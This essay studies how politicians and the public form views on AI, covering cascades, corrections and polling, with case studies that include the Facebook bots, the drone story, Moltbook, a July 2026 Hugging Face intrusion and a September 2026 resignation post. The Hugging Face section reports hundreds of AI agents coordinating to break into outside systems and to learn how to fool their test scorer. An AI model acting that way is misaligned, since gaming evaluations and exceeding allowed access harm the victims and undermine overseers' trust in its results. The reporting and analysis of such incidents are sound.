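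The survey was not about AI, and the researchers do not name social media as a source of the errors, but aides probably misjudge opinion on AI in a similar way. An aide who hears about AI mostly from technology companies may underestimate support for regulation, while one who hears mostly from safety campaigners may overestimate how often voters think about extinction. Aides' own habits could matter too. Reading LessWrong may lead an aide to assume that constituents worry about superintelligence, while an aide who likes using chatbots may assume that they aren't very worried.

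The direction of the error is harder to predict for AI. On older issues, conservative and business groups have well-known positions that push estimates in one direction. On AI, companies and safety groups both lobby, and some company heads have signed a warning about extinction. ControlAI has briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea, but industry appears to have far better access to governments. In British records from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Those figures are only a rough guide to what an American aide hears, because they cover British ministers, who were not ControlAI's main targets.

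Staff could also misjudge public opinion on AI by more than they misjudge it on taxes or guns. They have had decades of elections and polls to learn from on those issues, and few voters raise AI without prompting.

### Stories and expert information

Online narratives could influence lawmakers if lawmakers respond to stories as well as technical evidence. Schiff and Schiff tested whether they do in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave factual information, and one only described the think tank. All invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

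The stories increased engagement (clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar) by 30% compared with the plain description. If 10 in every 100 legislators responded to the plain description, about 13 would respond to a story. Expert information did about as well as the stories. Among legislators in both parties, stories about social and ethical problems worked as well as stories about the economy and competition with China.

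Schiff and Schiff's experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislator to look at an issue. Legislators in states with no AI laws were more likely to respond, so stories may matter most where an issue is new. A click shows interest rather than a change of mind, though Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as persuasive. Some of the clicks may have come from aides. The experiment took place before ChatGPT, and none of the stories they describe involved extinction.

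### Public consultations

Governments also ask citizens directly for written comments on proposed policies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations: an American one on AI models whose weights anyone can download, a Colombian one on a national AI plan, and an Australian one on responsible AI.

| Country | Length | Responses | Approximate population per response |
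|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 9 weeks | 510 | 52,000 |
| Colombia, 2024 | 9 days | 73 | 700,000 |
| United States, 2024 | 5 weeks | 326 | 1 million |

Aaronson and Moreno write that less than 1% of each population responded, but the share was far below 1%. In the United States, it was about 0.0001%.

George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), a summary of its researchers' work, reports that most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders, though the mix varied by country. In Colombia, 57.5% of respondents were academics, while in the United States 74% of comments came from individuals, a third of them anonymous. Some of these individuals may have been insiders, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured openly available models, which suggests that people with a stake in the question were the most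 likely to hear about the request for comments. The American form also had 52 sub-questions, enough to deter most people with a passing interest.

According to Aaronson and Moreno, all three governments largely failed to act on the comments they received. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. The US government did not explain how comments had influenced its report. This verdict seems harsh on Australia, which published a response to specific submissions and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialised oversight.

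Ignoring these comments is different from ignoring the public. If American officials had followed the anonymous comments, they would have adopted the preferences of a few dozen supporters of open models. A consultation can turn up arguments and problems that officials have missed, but 326 volunteers can't show what 340 million people want. Officials made so little use of the comments that they were probably neither misled about public opinion nor informed of it.

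### Captured or slow to listen

Some critics think a narrow debate about extinction has captured lawmakers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the narrative is already shaping policy. They point to von der Leyen's speech, to Bengio's appointment as chair of a working group on EU rules for AI, and to SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The paper reviews 81 academic articles on existential risk, so its claim about policy rests on examples. One example is weak because they say the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk into the centre of US policymaking, yet they also call him an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster.

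The opposite reading is that lawmakers have been slow to respond to a concern that most voters share. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards. Yet in the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analysed, 55.2% of the responses members proposed were about encouraging and investing in AI, and 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. The researchers say public unease may be outpacing parties' positions, but they caution that surveys and speeches from different countries and years can't establish this. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords complaining that the government had promised binding rules on the most powerful models and then stalled.

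The history of California's SB 1047 could suggest either that campaigners captured politicians or that politicians ignored the public. Campaigners worried about extinction helped write the bill, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Shockat Adam said in the British debate that four in five Americans had supported it and that intense lobbying had killed it. He did not name the poll, and answers about an unfamiliar state bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

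The evidence for capture is strongest in what politicians say. Von der Leyen and 125 British politicians put their names to wording from a single campaign sentence. The evidence is much weaker in what politicians enact, where it mostly shows delay. But delay doesn't prove that lawmakers have misread voters either, because they may know that most constituents want AI regulated and that hardly any will base their vote on it.

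## Why the first account of an event tends to last

Politicians and voters often form their view of an AI incident from reports published in the first few days, when hardly anyone knows what happened. Some of those reports are wrong, and people may repeat them for years after someone has corrected them. Research on information cascades helps explain how a mistake spreads among sensible people. A correction may not undo it, partly because of the continued influence effect, in which false information tends to go on shaping people's reasoning after it has been corrected.

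### How copying can lock in a mistake

In an information cascade, later people copy earlier ones and stop using their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who face the same decision one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

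Suppose people are deciding whether to believe a report that an AI system has escaped its developer's control. The report is equally likely to be true or false. Each person's evidence points to the right answer two times in three, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Ana goes first and follows her evidence, so Ben can tell from her choice what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

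| Ana's evidence | Ben's evidence | Probability | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4/9 | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | Both right half the time, otherwise they disagree |
| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | Both wrong half the time, otherwise they disagree |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both wrong |

Ana and Ben both choose correctly with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, both choose wrongly with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, and disagree with probability 2/9.

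If they agree, Carla, who is third, should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way. They are 2.5 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one (5/9 ÷ 2/9), and her evidence counts against them by a factor of only 2. Her choice then tells the fourth person nothing about her evidence. The fourth person is in the same position as Carla and copies too, as does everyone after that. If Ana and Ben disagree, their choices cancel out and Carla starts afresh. The chance that the group ends up copying a wrong answer is:

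(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7

The group is therefore right about 71% of the time, however large it grows, while Ana alone would have been right 67% of the time. A report that ten thousand people have accepted may rest on the evidence of two. If eleven people instead showed each other their evidence and followed the majority, they would be right 88% of the time.

But Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that cascades break easily, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose that after a cascade begins, someone publishes a fact that counts against the report and is as reliable as one person's private evidence. The odds in favour of the report drop from 2.5 to 1.25, and the next person whose own evidence contradicts the report will reject it. The paper describes a New Mexico village where 60% of growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947. Two years later only 3% were growing it, because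 the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

The model therefore explains how a false report can spread among people who are reasoning well, but it predicts that a good correction should stop the report quickly. If the report keeps spreading, either the correction didn't reach people or they didn't respond to it as the model assumes.

Online discussion differs from the model in ways that could help or hurt. People on X or Reddit can post their reasons and link to evidence, which should make them less likely to copy blindly. But someone may share a story because it is funny, and readers may take the share as a sign of belief. Most people also have no private evidence about what happened inside an AI company. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies that person immediately. When a company is the best-informed source on its own incident,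 hundreds of news articles may contain only what the company said.

### Fears that grow through repetition

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to think a danger is more likely when they can easily recall examples of it. In an availability cascade, some people voice a fear and others repeat it. The repetition makes the fear easier to recall and seem more plausible, so still more people repeat it.

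People join an availability cascade partly because they learn from what others seem to believe, and partly because they want others' approval. A member of a forum about AI risk might keep quiet about doubting an alarming story, while an employee of an AI company might keep quiet about believing it. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start these cascades "availability entrepreneurs". The term applies equally to the campaign groups that sponsor YouTube videos about extinction and the industry-backed groups that warn of "doomers".

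An availability cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns sometimes benefit society and sometimes harm it. One example of harm in their later chapter, *Controlling Availability Cascades* (2012), is mass anxiety about foods with no scientifically confirmed hazard. Repetition, like funding, therefore doesn't show whether a fear of AI is justified. Kuran and Sunstein's proposals included an easily accessible scientific database, so that people would depend less on popular perceptions.

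### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiment on the continued influence effect comes from the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe and repeat the 1994 experiment in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*. In the original, American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in the closet, and later read that the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty.

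Both groups remembered the messages about equally well. But when they explained the fire, the students who had read about the flammable materials mentioned them much more often, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. *Sources of the continued influence effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) reports that students who received an immediate correction relied on the false information as much as those who received it later.

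Johnson and Seifert showed what did help in an earlier version of the research, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993). In one experiment, 81 students read different versions of the fire story, and the researchers counted how many of their answers fitted the theory that carelessly stored materials were to blame.

| What students read | Answers blaming stored materials | Direct mentions of the materials |
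|---|---|---|
| Materials in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Materials, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Materials, then "empty", plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

Simply denying the first account had almost no effect, even though 95% of the students who read the denial remembered it. Adding another cause, petrol-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances, removed most of the first account's effect on how students explained the fire, but they still mentioned the materials.

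Johnson and Seifert argue that people need a cause to make sense of a story. If a correction removes the cause without replacing it, people go back to the old one. The false information persisted when it explained something, but in another of their experiments, students who read that a shop across the street sold the same materials rarely used this fact to explain the fire, even though 80% remembered it.

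When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire in that experiment, however, only 13% of all the students blamed the materials. The false information reappeared in their answers to questions about details such as the explosions and toxic fumes. A pollster who asks whether a debunked AI story is true may therefore find that few people believe it, even though many still draw on it when they explain why AI is dangerous.

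The students may have had good reason to doubt the correction, since an empty closet doesn't explain an explosion. If so, a correction that supplies a new cause works better partly because it is more believable.

### How well corrections work

Later research found smaller effects. Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided points between possible explanations. Out of 60 points, the group that had read the false information gave 21.7 to explanations based on it, and the control group gave 15.8. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, less than half the original effect. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

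*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information, but the remaining effect was very small (a correlation of −0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant. This small average can hide large effects in some situations. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original mistake. They worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it many times, or when the correction was delayed. The delay finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the warehouse experiment, where the "late" correction came only a few messages later.

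Corrections also seem less effective outside the laboratory. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combines 65 results. The correlation between receiving a correction and having less belief in a false claim was 0.48 when researchers had made up the claim, but 0.14 when it was already in circulation. People who have heard a claim from friends and newspapers for months have more to unlearn than people who first read it ten minutes ago.

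Research on corrections has had a similar problem. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this result came from combining two different measures. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 10 points and a correction lowers it by 5. Chan and Albarracín's analysis counted the 5 points removed as a success and the 5 remaining as a failure, so they averaged to zero, although the correction had removed half the error.

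In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined measure but reported that corrections alone reduced belief by 0.39 standard deviations. Of 52 later papers, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that had cited the 2023 study as evidence that corrections do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracin counted six. Even by the lower count, some specialists had passed on a misleading version of the result.

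Warning people in advance helps somewhat. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on outdated information after a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect. Journalists could give readers a similar warning when they cover a developing story. According to *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016), reporting an event piece by piece can lead journalists to publish mistakes about its cause, the kind of information that was hard to dislodge in the warehouse experiments.

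### Three AI stories and their corrections

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a study of chatbots that learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. When two bots trained by negotiating with each other, they drifted from normal English into repetition, such as "to me to me to me". By late July, news sites were reporting that the bots had invented a secret language and that alarmed engineers had shut them down.

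Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, corrected the story on July 31, 2017, and called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". The team had not rewarded the bots for sticking to English, and it changed the settings because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The first reports were right that the bots had stopped using ordinary English, but wrong that the researchers had panicked, which was the claim that made the story frightening.

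The correction gave readers another cause, an approach supported by the warehouse experiments, yet the claim survived. *USA Today* fact-checked the claim in July 2021, four years later, because people were sharing it again. The most likely reason is that many of them had never seen the correction, whereas everyone in a laboratory experiment reads it. If 1,000 people believe a story, 100 of them see the correction and half of those accept it, 950 will still believe the story even though the correction worked fairly well on the people who saw it.

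The drone story began in May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a conference in London. A published summary described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its human operator stopped it from attacking some of them, it killed the operator. The story spread worldwide on June 1. On June 2 the conference organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added Hamilton's statement that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

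This correction was quick, and it came from the source of the mistake. Several news organisations rewrote their headlines or reported the denial as a new story, so the corrected version is now easy to find. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on which version they remember. Hamilton withdrew his claim that the simulation had happened, but said the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. A reader who forgot the correction would still have understood his argument about badly designed goals, but would wrongly believe that the Air Force had evidence for it.

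Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People soon shared screenshots of agents apparently founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans listening. Some prominent technologists saw the posts as a sign of AI systems organising themselves. On February 2 the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Wiz also reported that the site could not check whether an AI had written a post.

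The sceptical version of the Moltbook story caught on quickly. Within a week of Wiz's report, *MIT Technology Review* was calling the site "AI theater". But some sceptics went further than the evidence allowed. Wiz showed that people could have written the famous posts, and that a few people could create many accounts. It didn't show that people had written any particular post, so concluding that every agent on Moltbook was a human in disguise was overconfident too, like the account it replaced.

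### The attack on Hugging Face

The first reports of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were right on the main points, but later investigations changed the details. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym, and it said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions.

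News organisations repeated OpenAI's account the same day. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) both reported that two models had attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The reporters had little choice but to rely on OpenAI, since they could hardly have checked its account of its own systems within hours. Their agreement added almost no evidence, because the account came from OpenAI alone.

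Two reports published on August 26 changed what was known about the event. OpenAI published one. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| | Accounts of July 21 | Reports of August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Two models | About 1,200 agents in contact with each other, of which about 700 joined the attack |
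| Motive | To obtain the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so as to fool it |
| Detection | OpenAI's security team discovered the activity | OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later |

The figures for scale are compatible, because an agent is one running copy of a model and two models can run as hundreds of agents. But "two models" suggests a pair of intruders, while Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents assigning one another tasks on a shared message board. A legislator who heard only the July version might ask for tighter security on test environments, but not for a way to monitor how agents cooperate.

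The change in motive is subtler. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, but within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the required answer for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for information about the scorer rather than for the answers. This was still cheating, as reported in July.

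The July statement about detection was the most misleading. Kahn and Forlini wrote that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data, on July 17, the day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. An internal alert followed on July 19, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20. Its staff did discover the activity internally, but only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

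The evidence so far on which version survived is mixed. METR and Redwood noted in August that media accounts commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym. OpenAI updated its July 21 post on July 28 and 29 but left in the sentence about obtaining test solutions, so anyone who rereads it will still find the original motive. The new figures for scale have done better than the corrected motive. Forlini's article featured them prominently, and an anonymous website called *The Hugging Face Incident* builds its whole explanation around the figures 1,200 and 700. Numbers are easier to repeat than the corrected motive, which takes a paragraph to explain. But one article and one website are weak evidence of what the public remembers.

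### First reports that hold up and corrections that don't

These four stories became well known partly because the first reports needed correcting, and few people study first reports that were accurate, so the stories can't show how often first reports are wrong. It is often reasonable to believe an early report. Even in the cascade example, people who copy the crowd are right slightly more often than people who rely on their own evidence. The July reports on Hugging Face were right about who did it, who the victim was and that the models had acted without instructions to attack. Those were probably the facts most readers needed.

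Corrections can also be wrong or self-serving. Facebook and the Air Force both had an interest in calming people down. On July 28 OpenAI said that what it had called a "pre-release model" was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The statement may be true, but it made the incident sound less relevant to customers, and outsiders couldn't easily check it. Most experiments on the continued influence effect treat the correction as true and any remaining belief in the original story as an error. But a reader who thinks a correction is 80% likely to be true should keep some belief in the original story.

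Readers can judge a correction partly by whether anyone can check it against evidence from before the dispute. Facebook's correction can be checked this way, because the researchers had described the bots' drift away from English in a paper published weeks before the alarming headlines. The Air Force's denial is harder to check, since outsiders have no list of its simulations. Wiz's finding about Moltbook rested on the site's own database, though Wiz sells security services and benefits from publicity about security failures.

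The METR and Redwood investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, could remove non-public information from the report and commented on its emphasis and tone. The investigators' conclusion about motive depends largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. However, METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted. Their main findings made the incident look larger and more organised than OpenAI's first account had, so OpenAI would have had little reason to choose this correction as spin.

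## The resignation post of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. Some journalists soon took the reaction to his posts as a sign of what the public thinks about AI. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI earlier that year and again in the weeks after the posts, so part of that interpretation can be checked.

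### The first five days

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Coxon published seven posts on the evening of September 8, Pacific time. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

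Coxon gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo (2026). In the *Journal*'s article, which To Vima republished, he said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Other reports followed within hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, covered the resignation at 07:33 UTC on September 9. By then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both statements and described such vague warnings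 as "impossible to validate or appraise".

Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. The original "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but paddo gives the figure as over 10% "this decade", which leaves about four years. Axios also opened its article by saying all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. The same kind of slip turned Paul Christiano's 50% estimate of a bad outcome into a headline about "doom".

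Politicians reacted almost as fast as reporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* names five members of Congress who had spoken by the afternoon of September 9. Among the Democrats, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Representative Don Beyer hoped that warnings like these would persuade his colleagues to regulate. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was inviting senators to a briefing the following week. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican known for wanting to beat China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

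That evening PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered the story on national television, with the *Journal*'s reporter as the guest. By September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a long essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down.

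### What 169 million views measure

News reports give different view counts for the post mainly because they appeared at different times. The earliest count here comes from The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of *TIME*'s interview with Coxon. Axios' interview with him, *Scoop*, and Forlini's *Fortune* article (2026) give later counts.

| Time | Views | Reported by |
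|---|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours after the post | Over 90 million | The Bhutanese |
| Around September 9 | Over 115 million | Axios |
| About 36 hours after the post | 142 million | Axios |
| Afternoon of September 10 | Over 150 million | Forlini |
| September 13 | 169 million | paddo |

Nearly 90% of the post's views through September 13 came in its first two days (150 / 169). Online attention often surges and fades this quickly, but public opinion rarely changes so fast.

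X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, even if the same person has already seen it. About 21% of US adults, or roughly 57 million people, use X. If every one of them had seen the post and nobody abroad had, 169 million views would mean about three each. If instead each reader saw it three times on average and 40% of readers were American, it would have reached about 22 million Americans directly, or 8% of adults. The three views per reader and the 40% share are guesses, but they show how a small part of the population can produce a huge view count. Many more people must have heard about the post from the news.

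Reporters treated views of the posts as a count of people. Huamani (2026) wrote in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, went further and cited "over 100 million accounts on X" as one sign that politicians and the public now take talk of extinction seriously. Lichtenberg also sensibly warned that a cascade can make agreement look much wider than it is.

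Views don't measure agreement either, because critics view posts too. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, for example, called this one "sanctimonious doomer posting". Lichtenberg reports that an earlier resignation post, by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, got roughly 1 million views and about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. That is one repost for every 200 views, and some people repost things to mock them. The other 199 views could have come from people who agreed, disagreed or kept scrolling.

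### Why earlier resignations spread less

Jan Leike's May 2024 post announcing his resignation from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many as Leike's and, over a similar period, roughly 150 times as many as Sharma's. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and looks to the political mood to explain why Coxon's drew more views.

The posts differed more than that suggests. Leike criticised his company's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, and left to study poetry. Coxon named two companies, a cause of death and a deadline. He had also helped build the models rather than working on safety, and senior colleagues who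 still had their jobs backed him within hours.

Circumstances had changed too. In July, AI models had broken out of their test environments, and OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the number as more than 1,300. Coxon and Amodei both signed the letter. Two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly.

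Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that earlier warnings didn't catch on because the public wasn't yet receptive, and that the July attack and AI's new results in mathematics changed this. Lambert also describes Coxon as "totally unaware" of what would happen. Coxon can't have been entirely unaware, since he had arranged an exclusive with a national newspaper, but he couldn't have planned on 150 million views.

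The main rival explanation is that Coxon's warning spread because opposition to data centres had already made many Americans angry with the companies he was accusing. Lichtenberg reports that three pollsters found opinion on data centres shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and *The Economist*/YouGov had both found at least 71% opposed to a local data centre, and 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction.

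The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Sharma resigned in the same month that opinion on data centres began to turn, but few people noticed the resignation. Anger may have needed another six months to build, or it may have had little to do with who shares a post about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that data centres and extinction are "two distinct channels of opposition" to AI. That seems right about people's reasons, since opponents of data centres mostly mention electricity and water. But someone who dislikes AI companies because of an electricity bill may still enjoy sharing a post in which an insider attacks them.

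Luck could also explain a good deal, because a post that a few large accounts happen to share early can spread much further than an equally convincing one they ignore. Three resignations with at least half a dozen differences between them are too few to show how much each difference mattered. In the visible-share formula, *m* was enormous for Coxon's post, and a large *m* is compatible with almost any level of public support.

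### Who Coxon is, and who helped him

The first reports described Jacob Coxon as an insider alarmed by his own work. A week later, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) described him as a committed believer in AI doom who had joined the companies and then chosen his moment to speak. The two accounts still overlap, since Goertzel accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher and that his fear "seems heartfelt".

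Much of Coxon's career is undisputed. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026.

Reports of how long Coxon stayed at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, according to Goertzel, who does not give a source for the shorter figure. Coxon told Axios that he had been there four months. He also said that employees' shares vest after six months and that he left two months before then, which is consistent with a four-month stay. Four months is therefore the better-supported figure, but it relies on Coxon's own account, because Anthropic did not comment in the early reports.

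Coxon cited the unvested shares as evidence of good faith, saying he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. That is fair as far as Anthropic goes, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, so anyone who believes that talk of doom raises the value of AI companies could say he stands to gain. That theory is strained, because he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Readers could also easily misunderstand what he had seen. Axios called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. But in the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors and was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. He told *TIME* that no single breakthrough had made him leave. His warning was a judgement about where the industry was heading, and people can assess much of it without access to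 secret models. The post's blunter claim that neither company was acting responsibly reached far more people than these qualifications did.

The evidence for Coxon's ties to effective altruism is mixed. Goertzel says Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. He also cites the Capital Research Center's claim that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, which provides much of the movement's funding. But he concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point", because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public.

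Even if every detail is right, a fellowship and a scholarship show only that Coxon probably knew these ideas before he joined OpenAI, not that he joined in order to resign publicly three years later. Goertzel points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to the movement, has advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, but he offers no evidence that Coxon was following that advice. Spending three years making models more powerful would be an odd way to follow it. Coxon told *TIME* that he regretted that work and that the dangers had taken time to sink in emotionally, which is compatible with having heard the arguments years earlier.

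The claim of coordinated publicity is weaker still, because all its sources are anonymous and no other outlet appears to have confirmed their account. On September 24, Pirate Wires said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the claim to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. One source reportedly said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

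Coxon did plan some publicity, because he gave the *Journal* its exclusive. He also told *TIME* that he hoped to keep explaining to people what the next few years would look like, like the group behind *AI 2027*. If a firm did book his interviews, that would matter to anyone who believed his denial, and it would help explain why he got so much coverage that week. It would not show whether he is right about AI, or explain the 90 million views in the first day, most of which must have come before anyone could have seen him on television.

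### Polls before and after the post

A good measure of the post's effect on opinion would compare answers to the same question, asked by the same pollster shortly before and shortly after September 8. Very few published results come close to this.

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
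| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 34% (March 2026) | 34% |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | None given | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | None given | 63% |

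Only the first two rows compare answers from the same year, and they show no increase in pessimism. If the September poll sampled about as many adults as the March poll (1,397), the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. By contrast, the share expecting more harm had risen 11 points in the year before March, when few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

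This comparison is weak because it relies on a question about daily life. Someone could read the post, come to fear extinction and still think AI will be useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been a much better test, but its release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 73%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals' concern rose 19 points from 2023 to September 2026, while conservatives' hardly changed. Three years is far too long a gap to attribute the rise to one post. The pattern also resembles the party shift in Pew's surveys, where Democrats had overtaken Republicans in concern about AI by June. Frightening news in September could have produced this pattern only if it alarmed liberals alone.

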